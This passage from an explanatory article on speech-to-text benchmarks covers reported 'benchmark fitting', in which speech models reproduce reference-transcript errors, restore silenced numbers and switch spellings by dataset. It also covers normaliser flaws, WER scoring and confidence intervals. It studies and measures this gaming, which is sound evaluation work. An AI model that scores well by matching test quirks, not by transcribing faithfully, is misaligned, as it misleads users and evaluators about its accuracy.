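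The models could recognise the words they left out. When the researchers cut a set of similar clips down to the opening courtesy, Parakeet transcribed it every time and Cohere Transcribe 94% of the time, but neither ever included it when transcribing the full clips. Phi-4 also always left it out of its English transcripts, but included the thanks in 61% of its Spanish translations of the same recordings.

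### Silenced numbers and spelling switches

In another probe, the researchers replaced a spoken number with silence and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. They silenced every mention of the number in the clip, with a small margin on each side. They chose numbers because it is seldom possible to guess them from the rest of a sentence.

On VoxPopuli, Cohere Transcribe restored 27% of the silenced numbers, Higgs 15%, Canary-Qwen 14% and Granite 10%. For numbers that were especially hard to guess from the sentence, the rates rose to 36% for Cohere Transcribe, 23% for Higgs, 24% for Canary-Qwen and 19% for Granite. Ordinary guessing would have produced lower rates on these numbers. On LibriSpeech, the highest rates were about 40%.

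In one VoxPopuli clip, a speaker says that a committee voted on more than 1,600 amendments to a draft budget, but the reference has "more than 1 amendments". Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Phi-4 and Parakeet all made the same error, writing "1" or "one". The researchers had also silenced the budget's year, 2011, and one model wrote it anyway.

This probe gives weaker evidence than the reference errors do. The researchers compared real VoxPopuli clips with the same sentences in the voices of new Parliament speakers. Only Cohere Transcribe and Canary-Qwen restored significantly more numbers from the real clips. Whisper also restored some numbers, though it rarely repeated reference errors. Restoring one number proves little, because a model can sometimes guess a year from the subject of a speech.

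The third probe used alternative spellings that sound identical. VoxPopuli always has "Mr" and LibriSpeech always has "Mister", while LibriSpeech's references contain both "any one" and "anyone". A model that always uses the same form will match one group of references and miss the other. The researchers therefore calculated how often a model matched each group and took the lower rate. A model that picks at random can't be expected to exceed 50%.

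Six of the 11 models significantly exceeded 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and eight exceeded it on "any one" and "anyone". Some reached about 90%. In one LibriSpeech clip whose reference has "any one", six models wrote it as two words, but only two did so in a clip whose reference has "anyone". At least four models must have changed their spelling between the clips, even though the audio didn't indicate which spelling to use.

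The three probes don't single out exactly the same models. Hume AI had already noticed this in July in a preliminary version of the tests, when Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) concluded in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that models fit benchmarks in more than one way. The most serious way is repeating a wrong word, because the transcript then contradicts the recording. A spelling switch leaves the meaning intact, but it suggests that the model can tell which collection a clip came from.

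### Cloned voices and fresh recordings

The researchers next tried to find out what in a recording makes a model follow the reference. They used a speech generator to produce the same sentences in different voices.

Six models dropped the words "Thank you" when transcribing the real clip. Five dropped them when the clip used a clone of the same speaker's voice, and only Phi-4 did when it used a clone of someone who spoke in Parliament after all the models had finished training. All 11 models included the words when the voice was generic. Across the whole test, clones of VoxPopuli speakers produced results similar to the real recordings, while generic voices lowered the rate of repeated mistakes for many models.

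Generated speech might differ from real speech in other ways, so the researchers also collected real Parliament recordings from June 2026. They followed VoxPopuli's original procedure and confirmed that the new references had the same typical mistakes, including missing thanks. In a further test, they added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of the old clips. These are the rates at which the six fitted models repeated reference errors:

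| Model | VoxPopuli clips | Parliament recordings from 2026 | VoxPopuli clips with conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 15% | 5% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 12% | 20% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 17% | 3% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 12% | 6% |

On the new recordings, the other five models had rates between 7% and 14%, higher than on the old recordings for all but Qwen3. The two groups therefore became much more alike. Some of the remaining errors may be ones any model could make without having learned the benchmark. The human check covered only the old recordings, so the panel may also have flagged more false errors in the new ones. Phi-4 is the clearest exception, because its rate did not fall at all.

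The effect of the added conversation is harder to dismiss, because it left the original clip unchanged and still sharply reduced repeated mistakes in every fitted model except Granite. Adding VoxPopuli audio instead left the rate of repeated mistakes roughly unchanged. When the researchers attached VoxPopuli audio to clips in the new speakers' cloned voices, the rate for five of the six models was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than when they attached conversation.

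Moderate background noise cut Canary-Qwen's rate from 22% to 3% and Parakeet's from 17% to 4%, but left Cohere Transcribe's at 29%. A benchmark that only adds noise to old public recordings may therefore still reward some fitted models.

The researchers could also reduce this behaviour by changing a model's internal values. They measured how these values differed between clips followed by VoxPopuli audio and clips followed by audiobook speech, then removed that difference while the model transcribed real VoxPopuli clips. Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet then repeated 82% to 92% fewer of the reference's mistakes. Their error rates rose against the original references but fell by a quarter or more against the corrected ones, so less accurate transcripts had been scoring better on the benchmark.

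### What the study leaves open

Lebryk and colleagues tested neither Scribe v2 nor any Gemini model, so their results are not direct evidence about the first two places in AA-WER 2.0. Whisper Large v3, an open model in the February ranking, repeated only 2% of the reference errors and had one of the largest improvements after Artificial Analysis corrected VoxPopuli, as expected of a model that follows the recordings.

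The researchers did not test Chirp 2 either. Benchmark fitting could explain why its score got worse after the correction, but the fitting would have to be unusually strong. A model's score gets worse only if its output matches the old text at more than roughly half of the corrected places, and of the 11 open models, only Cohere Transcribe did so, at 52%. A tendency to tidy up speech is at least as plausible an explanation.

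Hugging Face has since added a "Benchmark fitting" tab to the Open ASR Leaderboard. According to Lebryk, it applies the reference-error and spelling tests to all the leaderboard's models. Scribe v2 and Chirp 2 were both on the leaderboard in March, so the tab is the obvious place to look for evidence about them.

Nobody yet knows how the models acquired the behaviour. Lebryk and colleagues suggest that developers may have chosen between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, or that test material leaked into the training data. Shared speakers in the training and test sets don't explain it. Lebryk and colleagues found that 40% of VoxPopuli's test speakers also appear in the training set in Hugging Face's copy, although Wang and colleagues had meant to keep the speakers apart. But the fitted models repeated 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the others.

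Leaked test text is another possible explanation. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* that even a tiny amount of test text in a language model's training data can bias its transcripts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cohere Transcribe and Parakeet do not use a ready-made language model to write their output.

A model can also learn a dataset's transcription quirks through ordinary training. Trelis, which publishes a cleaned version of VoxPopuli's training data, trained a model on the original transcripts. The model's error rate on VoxPopuli fell from 8.26% to 3.77%, but rose on other speech, in one case from 10.93% to 24.27%. With the cleaned transcripts, the VoxPopuli rate fell further, to 3.12%, and error rates on other speech rose less. Trelis has an interest in this comparison and keeps its cleaning method secret.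 Still, the result fits the other evidence and shows that a developer could end up with a model fitted to a dataset's quirks without using the test set.

Once the references are corrected, models no longer gain by repeating mistakes in them. A model that recognises a benchmark may still have an advantage, such as restoring an unclear number correctly, so Hugging Face and Artificial Analysis also use unpublished recordings. Hume AI has an interest here too, because it runs a benchmark with its own unpublished recordings, but it has released its code so that others can repeat the tests.

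### Finding errors in your own references

A small team can't listen to every recording several times, but it can use the panel method to decide where to listen. The team runs several models on the test recordings and lists the places where the models agree with each other but not with the reference. In VoxPopuli, the human corrections included 93% of these places. A person should still listen to each one, since models can make the same mistake, especially with names and unusual words.

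The method also misses an error if one panel member repeats the wrong reference, because the panel is then no longer unanimous. It is therefore best to leave out models that might have trained on the test set, and to check a random sample of passages where no model disagreed with the reference.

Using the competing systems' transcripts to find errors in the reference can also bias it in their favour. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, which reports a November 2026 comparison of 11 live dictation systems. A program proposed a change wherever several systems agreed with each other but not with the reference, and one listener accepted or rejected it. The researchers then rebuilt the reference once for each system, keeping only the changes that the program would have proposed without that system's vote. No system's error rate rose by more than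 0.3 points, although one rose by 1.2 points under a stricter rule for proposing changes. This check is worth repeating in any comparison that corrects its reference this way, especially if the leading models are less than a point apart.

### What the speaker said or what the speaker meant

Even a reference transcript without mistakes can follow one of two conventions. A verbatim reference keeps repetitions and self-corrections, while an intended-text reference gives the message the speaker meant to convey. A court or a speech therapist may need every false start, but someone dictating an email usually wants none of them.

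Mansoor and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. A member of their team read 106 messages aloud, and the researchers kept both the script and a corrected record of what the reader said. The two texts differed in 85 of the messages and in 453 of 10,776 words. The reader had added 242 words, left out 88 and changed 123.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime each have a setting that removes fillers, repetitions and self-corrections. The researchers ran both models with and without it. On the 73 messages recorded in a quiet room, the word error rates were:

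| Model and setting | Against the script | Against the spoken words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, default | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Smart mode | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Scribe v2 Realtime, default | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| Scribe v2 Realtime, clean-up setting | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Gemini's Smart mode was clearly the best of all the systems and settings when scored against the script, but there was no clear winner when they were scored against the spoken words. Gemini's default setting had the lowest error rate in that second comparison, but its lead over the two clean-up settings was small enough to be due to chance. The order of the three also changed when the researchers altered the rule for proposing corrections.

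Scribe v2 Realtime's clean-up setting improved its score even when the reference was a verbatim transcript of the spoken words. With the default setting, its output contained extra words equal to 5.7% of that transcript, so most of the additions were not repetitions by the reader. This result comes from the live model and one person's voice and can't be applied to Scribe v2, but developers using the live version should try both settings.

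Artificial Analysis chose the verbatim convention for all three datasets, which suits a test of whether a model recognises speech. It is less natural for some of the voice-agent tasks in AA-AgentTalk, because the agent has to work out the speaker's corrections from the transcript. In the sample prompt where a customer says "A A C, excuse me, A C C", a product that returned only the corrected letters would be scored as making five deletions, although the company needs only those letters to find the account.

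Public rankings often mix the two conventions. Of the eight test sets in Hugging Face's main English average, AMI, Earnings22, GigaSpeech and TED-LIUM keep at least some hesitations or repetitions in their references, while SPGISpeech, VoxPopuli and the two LibriSpeech sets do not. The normaliser removes fillers such as "um", but not every repeated or abandoned phrase. A model with one consistent style will therefore lose marks on some sets. A model that recognises each set and adapts its style will do better, so the average rewards the kind of switching that Lebryk and colleagues found.

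If you run your own test, it helps to choose the transcription convention before running any model and to give every model the setting that matches it. If the transcripts have more than one use, you can start with the verbatim text and mark each repetition and abandoned phrase. A program can then delete the marked words to produce most of the intended text, and you can score each use on the same recordings.

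## Running the models and computing the score

Artificial Analysis sends the audio to each model, normalises the model's transcript and the reference transcript, and aligns the two to count the errors. It then averages the error rates within each dataset and combines the three averages into a score.

### Sending the audio

Artificial Analysis tests models through the same endpoints that paying customers use, so a model can have a different score for each company that hosts it. On the November 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's open model Whisper Large v3 has a word error rate of 4.1% on fal.ai, 4.5% on Together AI and 10.1% on Replicate. The model's weights should be the same on all three, so the difference probably comes from the software around them, such as the way it handles long recordings.

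A model's settings also affect its score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has an error rate of 2.8% at its high setting and 3.6% at its low one, a larger difference than Scribe v2's lead in February. The high setting costs more than twice as much and takes about five times as long.

A general model such as Gemini also needs an instruction. Artificial Analysis gives the same prompt to every model that accepts one: "Transcribe the audio verbatim, outputting only spoken words in sequence." This calls for the same verbatim style as the references and discourages summaries, headings and comments, which would count as inserted words. A fixed prompt keeps the tester from favouring one model with better instructions, but it won't suit every model equally well. Customers who adjust the prompt to their own recordings may get lower error rates than those in the benchmark.

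For the streaming version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis sends the same recordings at the speed of speech, usually in pieces of 20 milliseconds.

### Cutting the long calls

Every model can process the short clips in AA-AgentTalk and VoxPopuli whole, but the Earnings22 calls are too long for some endpoints. Artificial Analysis first submits the whole call. If the endpoint rejects it, times out or returns an incomplete transcript, the company splits the call into pieces of about nine minutes. If that fails too, it uses pieces of about 30 seconds. It cuts at pauses where possible, then joins the transcripts and scores the combined text against the reference for the whole call.

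In November, Artificial Analysis named seven models that needed the calls split into pieces. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and GPT-4o Mini Transcribe, Amazon's Nova 2 Pro and Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe got nine-minute pieces. Inworld STT 1, NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B and Alibaba's Qwen3 ASR Flash got 30-second pieces. Scribe v2 is not on the list, so it presumably transcribed the calls whole.

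Cutting can add errors at the edges of each piece, where the model lacks the audio on the other side of the cut. A cut can also split a word, which *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) describes as perhaps the main shortcoming of cutting at fixed intervals. The model also loses wider context, such as an earlier passage where the same speaker pronounced a name more clearly.

Flynn and Ragni (2026), in *Beyond the Utterance*, measured both effects with research models that they trained on podcasts. On Earnings22, a model that transcribed the calls in separate 20-second pieces had an error rate of 27.6%. The rate fell to 26.2% when the pieces overlapped and the researchers kept only the middle of each. Well-placed cuts also raised the error rate. On a set of TED talks, it was 7.1% with cuts at the utterance boundaries supplied with the set and 6.8% without them.

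Flynn and Ragni measured the value of wider context by training separate models on stretches of audio from 10 seconds to one hour long. The largest improvement came between 10 and 20 seconds. On Earnings22, 5.5 minutes of context reduced errors by about 11.2% compared with 10 seconds, and 21.8 minutes reduced them by 11.5%. Longer stretches brought no further gain. A nine-minute piece should therefore contain nearly all the useful context, but a 30-second piece may not. These models made far more errors than the leaders in AA-WER 2.0, so the exact figures may not apply to those leaders.

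Cutting long recordings into pieces can also reduce errors. Some models that transcribe a long recording in one pass occasionally get stuck and repeat a phrase until they reach their length limit. *Murmur* (Lee, Kamahori and Kasikci, 2026) tested two such models on four sets of meetings. On English meetings recorded with headsets, cutting the audio into pieces of up to five and a half minutes lowered the error rate of one model, VibeVoice-ASR, from 30.4% to 23.8%. A repetition loop then spoiled only one piece instead of the whole meeting. Whether a model got stuck varied from one run to the next, so long recordings are worth running more than once.

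Artificial Analysis' approach could therefore raise the error rate of a model that needs 30-second pieces, or of one that accepts a whole call and then gets stuck. The effect on the final score is probably small, because the calls make up only a quarter of it. If cutting raised a model's error rate on the calls from 6% to 6.6%, its AA-WER would rise by 0.15 points. Customers with long recordings would also have to cut them for these endpoints, so they would get the extra errors too.

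### Normalising both texts

OpenAI wrote its normaliser for scoring its own Whisper models, as it explains in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). On several datasets, the normaliser cut the word error rate by up to half, usually because of one quirk, such as reference transcripts that put a space inside contractions.

For English, the program converts the text to lower case and deletes anything in brackets, along with "um", "uh", "hmm" and similar sounds. It writes out contractions and titles, removes punctuation, converts number words to digits and changes British spellings to American ones. OpenAI's own test cases, which appear in Qodo's *Testing English Text Normalization Components in OpenAI Whisper*, include these:

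| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Mr. Park visited Assoc. Prof. Kim Jr. | mister park visited associate professor kim junior |
| she's been like | she has been like |
| july third twenty twenty | july 3rd 2020 |
| two hundred million dollars | $200000000 |
| seventy six per cent | 76% |
| nine double one | 911 |

The result isn't meant for reading. It only has to be the same for every correct way of writing the sentence.

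OpenAI's researchers developed the rules by looking for harmless differences that counted against Whisper, and warned that the normaliser might therefore suit Whisper's style too well. Other benchmarks have adopted it anyway. Hugging Face follows it closely on the Open ASR Leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis built its own version on top of it. These are some of the pairs that Artificial Analysis added to the list of equivalents:

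| Version | Difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2026) | Grouping of digits | 1405 553 272 and 1405553272 |
| 2.0 | Full hours | 7:00pm and 7pm |
| 2.0 | Spoken symbols | engagement underscore rate and engagement_rate |
| 2.0 | British and American spelling | totalled and totaled |
| 2.0 | Spelling of names | Mateo and Matteo |
| 2.1 (April 2026) | Hyphens in codes | CLM-2024-0873 and CLM 2024 0873 |
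| 2.1 | Spelled-out names | S I N G H and S-I-N-G-H |
| 2.1 | Ranges | 15-20 minutes and fifteen to twenty minutes |
| 2.2 (May 2026) | Web and email addresses | gmail.com and gmail dot com |
| 2.2 | Units | mg/dL and milligrams per deciliter |
| 2.2 | Fractions | 1.25 inches and one and a quarter inches |

Version 2.0 also preserves leading zeros in codes, which OpenAI's program can drop. Many of the additions concern codes, numbers and technical terms, which are common in speech to voice agents but rare in audiobooks.

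The list of alternative name spellings covers only names in Artificial Analysis' own recordings, so other testers need their own list. Accepting both "Mateo" and "Matteo" is fair to the models because the two sound the same, but a voice agent that looks up customers by name needs the right spelling.

### Aligning the texts and counting the errors

The smallest number of edits between the two texts, which word error rate counts, is called the Levenshtein distance. To find it, a program fills in a grid in which D(i, j) is the smallest number of edits between the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the transcript:

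D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1 and D(i − 1, j − 1) + c

The first option treats the reference word as deleted, and the second treats the transcript's word as inserted. The third pairs the two words, with c = 0 if they match and c = 1 if they differ. Along the edges of the grid, where one text has no words yet, the number of edits is the number of words in the other text. The last cell gives the total number of errors.

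Artificial Analysis illustrates normalisation with the sentence "Hello, I'm Dr. Smith. I have twenty-five patients today." Suppose that a model gets the name wrong and writes "hello i am doctor swift i have 25 patients today". Without normalisation, a word matches only if every character is the same:

| Reference | Transcript | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hello, | hello | Substitution |
| I'm | i | Substitution |
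| (none) | am | Insertion |
| Dr. | doctor | Substitution |
| Smith. | swift | Substitution |
| I | i | Substitution |
| have | have | None |
| twenty-five | 25 | Substitution |
| patients | patients | None |
| today. | today | Substitution |

That makes eight errors against nine reference words. After normalisation, the reference has ten words: "hello i am doctor smith i have 25 patients today". The first four match. Replacing "smith" with "swift" takes one edit, while a deletion followed by an insertion would take two, so the program counts one substitution. The remaining five words add no errors.

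| | Model writes "swift" | Model writes "smith" |
|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 8 errors in 9 words, 89% | 8 errors in 9 words, 89% |
| With normalisation | 1 error in 10 words, 10% | No errors |

Without normalisation, the model scores the same whether it gets the name right or wrong.

The program always finds the smallest possible total, but several alignments can often produce it. In the first alignment, it could also have treated "i" as the insertion and paired "I'm" with "am". The choice doesn't affect the score, but it matters to someone who wants to know which words a model gets wrong. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) proposes a more precise method for that purpose.

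Normalisation also changes the number of reference words. "Forty three thousand two hundred and sixty dollars" is eight words, but the normaliser turns it into one, "$43260". In a 20-word sentence that contains this amount, the reference shrinks to 13 words, so a mistake in any other word adds 7.7 percentage points to the sentence's word error rate instead of 5. A wrong amount counts as one error, whether the model got one digit wrong or all of them.

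### Correct transcripts that lose marks

A normaliser that is too strict counts harmless differences as errors. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) gives several examples from OpenAI's normaliser. In one, the reference is "One hundred, two, one, one." and the model writes "100, 2, 1, 1.", which is also correct. The normaliser deletes the commas before it reads the numbers, so it turns the reference into the single number 10211 but leaves the model's text as four words. This counts as one substitution and three insertions against one reference word, an error rate of 400%.

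The list of fillers includes "mm", so the program also deletes the abbreviation for millimetres when it is a separate word. It changes "10 mm" to "10", but "10mm" to "10 mm".

Punctuation can have a larger effect because it appears throughout a text. In a sample from the documentation of WhisperNormalizer, the package that Artificial Analysis extended, "I'm" with a straight apostrophe becomes "i am", but "it's" with a curly apostrophe becomes "it s", which does not match "it is". A model that writes curly apostrophes would therefore get at least one word error for almost every contraction. At two contractions per hundred words, that adds two points or more to its error rate. Artificial Analysis added a rule for this in version 2.2, so the problem could have affected the February ranking.

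Kacprzak and Fraś also measured how much the treatment of numbers matters across a whole test set. VoxPopuli comes with two versions of each transcript, one with digits and one with number words. After basic cleaning, the two English versions differed by 0.98% when scored against each other. When the researchers converted the numbers in both, the difference fell to 0.31%, mostly because of word divisions such as "well being" and "wellbeing". When they converted only one, it rose to as much as 1.33%, which is larger than Scribe v2's 0.6-point lead in February.

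Such differences can reverse a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper Large v3 on the English recordings twice, once normally and once with a sample text that led it to write numbers as words. Against the references with number words, the error rates were:

| | Whisper, normal | Whisper, prompted to write number words |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers left as they are | 8.46% | 8.38% |
| Numbers converted in both texts | 7.87% | 8.36% |

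The prompt made the transcripts slightly worse overall, but without number conversion they appeared slightly better.

### Wrong transcripts that escape a penalty

A normaliser that is too lenient hides real errors. OpenAI's normaliser can do this and also count a correct transcript as wrong, because it handles leading zeros inconsistently. In the copy of its code that Hugging Face publishes, the written form "0610" becomes "610", while the spoken form "zero six one zero" becomes "0610". A model that correctly writes "0610" is therefore marked wrong if the reference has the number in words. If the reference has it in digits, a model that drops the zero and writes "610" is marked correct. Artificial Analysis preserves the leading zero, which fixes both problems.

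The best example is a repeated amount. Suppose that a speaker says "twelve million, twelve million", perhaps to make sure the listener heard it. OpenAI's program ignores the comma and reads the words as one number. After "twelve million" it has 12,000,000. The second "twelve" makes 12,000,012, and the second "million" multiplies the last twelve, which gives 24,000,000. If the model writes digits, however, the program starts a new number at the second "12". Since version 2.1, Artificial Analysis has kept the repeated amounts apart. With a reference written in words, the rule changes the count as follows:

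| Model's output | Errors with OpenAI's program | Errors with the rule in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million, 12 million | 2 | 0 |
| 24 million | 0 | 2 |
| 12 million | 1 | 1 |

With OpenAI's program, a model that doubled the amount would have had a perfect score, while one that transcribed it correctly would have had an error rate of 200%.

Brackets caused a similar problem. OpenAI's program deletes everything inside them, on the assumption that it is a note such as "[music]". It therefore deletes the area code from a phone number like "(303) 775-4498", and the model gets an error for digits it transcribed correctly. If a model puts an invented sentence in brackets, the program deletes that too, and the model isn't penalised. Version 2.1 removes only notes and keeps transcribed words.

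Each new rule of this kind can hide real errors. A program that ignores hyphens and spaces in codes must still count an error if a model writes "150" for the F-150, a pickup truck, or "50" for "$50". Artificial Analysis says that version 2.1 keeps such letters and symbols for this reason. Deleting fillers can also remove meaningful words, since OpenAI's list includes "mhm", which may be a caller's whole answer to a yes-or-no question. In its separate test of speaker labels, Artificial Analysis counts "mm-hmm" as a word.

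Anyone who writes or extends a normaliser can check it with two lists, one of pairs that it must treat as equal and one of pairs that it must keep apart:

| Must be equal | Must stay different |
|---|---|
| 7:00pm and 7pm | 7pm and 7am |
| twenty-five and 25 | 15 and 50 |
| AB-12345 and AB 12345 | AB 12345 and AB 1234 |
| negative twelve percent and -12% | 12% and -12% |
| zero six one zero and 0610 | 0610 and 610 |

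It helps to rerun both lists after every change, because a rule that fixes one pair can break another. The examples should come from the transcripts of all the models in the test. If they come from only one model, the new rules will mostly help that model, the risk OpenAI's researchers described.

A tester can also use Kacprzak and Fraś's comparison to check the whole test set, by writing the references once with digits and once with words, normalising both and scoring one against the other. Any errors come from the normaliser or from slips in the two texts. In their own Polish normaliser, Kacprzak and Fraś converted numbers before removing punctuation, so that commas could still separate one number from the next. On a small set of recordings from the Polish parliament, this reduced the difference between the two versions from more than 2% to zero.

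### Averaging within a dataset

Each recording now has an error rate, and Artificial Analysis averages these rates within each dataset, weighted by the length of the audio:

dataset WER = sum of (length × WER of each recording) ÷ total length

Suppose a model makes five errors in a 10-second clip of 25 words and five in a 100-second clip of 250 words, for error rates of 20% and 2%. The plain average is 11%, because it counts both clips equally. Weighting by duration gives (10 × 20% + 100 × 2%) ÷ 110, or 3.6%, the same as dividing the ten total errors by the 275 total words.

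The two methods agree here only because both speakers talk at the same speed. Weighting by audio length generally gives slow speech and long pauses more influence than dividing total errors by total words does. AA-AgentTalk includes people who speak slowly on purpose, so each word in those clips counts for a little more. The effect is probably slight, but recalculating the score from word counts may not give exactly the published figure.

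Each recording also counts in proportion to its length, so the longest AA-AgentTalk clip, at 109 seconds, counts nearly 14 times as much as the shortest, at eight seconds.

### Combining the datasets

Finally, Artificial Analysis combines the three averages:

AA-WER = 0.5 × AA-AgentTalk + 0.25 × VoxPopuli + 0.25 × Earnings22

For Scribe v2, the February error rates from Artificial Analysis contribute to the score as follows:

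| Dataset | Error rate | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | 1.6% | 0.5 | 0.800 |
| VoxPopuli | 1.8% | 0.25 | 0.450 |
| Earnings22 | 4.1% | 0.25 | 1.025 |
| AA-WER | | | 2.275, published as 2.3% |

Earnings22 has only a quarter of the weight but contributes 45% of Scribe v2's score, because the model's error rate there is more than twice as high as on either of the other datasets. ElevenLabs therefore has the most room to lower the score further on these earnings calls. Halving the error rate on them would take half a point off the total, compared with 0.4 points for AA-AgentTalk.

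The weights happen to be close to each dataset's share of the audio. AA-AgentTalk makes up 52% of the roughly eight hours, VoxPopuli 25% and Earnings22 24%. Averaging all the recordings by length, without dataset weights, would have given Scribe v2 a score of about 2.2%.

The published component scores are rounded to one decimal place, so the 1.6% could be anything from 1.55% to 1.65%. Given the rounding in all three components, Scribe v2's exact score could be anywhere from 2.225% to 2.325%. The overall scores are also rounded, so Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9% and Voxtral Small at 3.0% could be almost level or nearly 0.2 points apart.

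## Testing whether the leader is really ahead

Rounding can change each model's score by only a few hundredths of a point, far less than the 0.6-point gap between Scribe v2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of speakers and calls can change the scores much more. Both models' error rates would have changed with a different eight hours of similar audio, and Scribe v2 might not have kept its lead.

### The lead in words

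It helps to turn the percentages into words. At an assumed 150 words a minute, the three datasets have these sizes:

| Dataset | Words | Scribe v2's errors | Words in 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | 37,500 | 600 | 38 |
| VoxPopuli | 17,900 | 320 | 18 |
| Earnings22 | 17,300 | 710 | 17 |

Gemini 3 Pro's lead on VoxPopuli is 0.1 points, or about 18 words in 628 clips. Because of rounding, the actual gap could be between zero and 36 words. If Scribe v2 had omitted "Thank you" from nine clips, that would account for 18 words. Scribe v2's lead of 0.6 points across the whole test is roughly 440 words.

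A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference could be luck. If each word had the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, an error rate measured on N words would have a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured value. With AA-WER's weights, the margin on the difference between Scribe v2 and Gemini 3 Pro is about 0.16 points either way.

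Scribe v2's lead is almost four times that margin. The 0.1-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Voxtral Small falls inside it, so the order of second and third place means very little. But the formula leaves out two things. The models being compared transcribe the same clips, so hard words that both get wrong cancel out of the difference, which makes the true margin narrower. Errors also come in clusters, which makes the margin wider.

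### Why errors cluster

A model that transcribes one speaker's accent poorly will make mistakes in every clip from that speaker. A company name that it can't recognize may come up 20 times in one earnings call. A second clip from the same speaker therefore adds less information than a clip from someone new, and a formula that treats every word or clip as independent overstates how certain the result is.

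Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured how ignoring the correlation between utterances affects confidence intervals. They simulated two systems with true error rates of 10.0% and 9.5% on 3,000 utterances of 100 words each, 1,000 times for each setting. A correct 95% interval should contain the true difference in about 95% of the runs. When the utterances came in groups of 30 with a weak correlation of 0.05 within each group, intervals calculated without accounting for the groups contained it in 78.1% of the runs, and with a correlation of 0.4, in 41.2%. Intervals calculated with the groups taken into account contained it in 94% to 96% of the runs.

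They found the same problem in real recordings. On the AMI meetings, with utterances divided into 135 groups by speaker and meeting, an improved model beat an older one by 1.80 points. The interval that ignored the groups ran from 1.67 to 1.94 points, while the correct one ran from 1.51 to 2.09, about twice as wide. On 235 everyday conversations, the correct interval was about one and a half times as wide as the one that ignored the groups.

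If clustering only doubled the margin on Scribe v2's lead, the lead would still be safe. But those two collections had 135 and 235 groups, and the Earnings22 part of AA-WER has six calls. More words from the same people can't make up for the shortage. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) explains why, using a test of whether a model's error rate differs between two groups of speakers:

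Z = difference in error rate ÷ (spread between speakers × √(2 ÷ speakers per group))

A larger Z is stronger evidence of a real difference. Longer recordings give a more precise error rate for each person, but only adding more people reduces the effect of differences between them. If speakers' error rates typically vary by 3 points, a tester needs about 110 speakers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% level.

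AA-AgentTalk is better suited than Earnings22 to comparing two models. Artificial Analysis hasn't said how many people recorded it, but the published shares of recording devices all match multiples of 1/117 after rounding, which suggests that about 117 people recorded four clips each. That would be a reasonable number for comparing two models overall, but it leaves only about seven people per accent.

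### Bootstrapping a confidence interval

The bootstrap is a way to estimate the effect of chance from the test results themselves. A program draws many new test sets at random from the existing one, recalculates the result for each and looks at how much it varies. Liu and Peng's version draws whole groups instead of single clips:

1. For each recording, note the number of reference words and the number of errors by model A and by model B.
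2. Group the recordings so that related errors stay together. Use one group per speaker or, for calls and meetings, one group per conversation.
3. If there are K groups, draw K of them at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Use the same draw for both models.
4. Subtract A's total errors from B's and divide by the total number of reference words.
5. Repeat the draw at least 1,000 times.
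6. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval. If it lies entirely above zero, A's lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of recordings.

For a score with fixed weights, such as AA-WER, the tester should resample each dataset separately and then combine the three differences with the usual weights. If the speakers are not labeled, the tester can estimate which utterances belong together and resample those groups, as *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) proposes.

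Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap can hide a real difference between them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which ranks language models, notes that comparing two systems item by item can establish a reliable order even when their intervals overlap heavily. It also reports the range of places that each system takes across the resampled tests, and treats the top of the ranking as a group of systems that the data can't separate. Testers could do the same for a speech-to-text ranking.

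The number of comparisons also matters, because among dozens of models some will score better than they should by luck, and the first-place model is more likely than most to be one of them. Mansoor and colleagues therefore called a difference between dictation systems clear only if its interval excluded zero and it also passed a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of comparisons grows. Their intervals came from resampling clips by a single reader, so they show how results vary between messages but not between people.

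The bootstrap works badly with few groups. Resampling the 30 contributors to the test set of *Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of Persian read speech, gives wider intervals than resampling clips. With eight groups, the intervals can be misleading. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) tested whether background information in the prompt improved transcripts of oral-history interviews. For a GPT-4o model, resampling the eight interviewees gave an interval of −0.1 to 1.0 points, narrower than the −1.1 to 1.0 from resampling individual recordings. The researchers warned against treating the narrower interval as stronger evidence, because the limits of such an interval depend heavily on which few people are in the sample.

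The six calls are an even smaller sample. Artificial Analysis could calculate a confidence interval for them, but readers would learn more from the result for each call. Artificial Analysis gives 95% confidence intervals for its speaker-labelling index but mentions none for AA-WER.

### Where the lead over Gemini 3 Pro comes from

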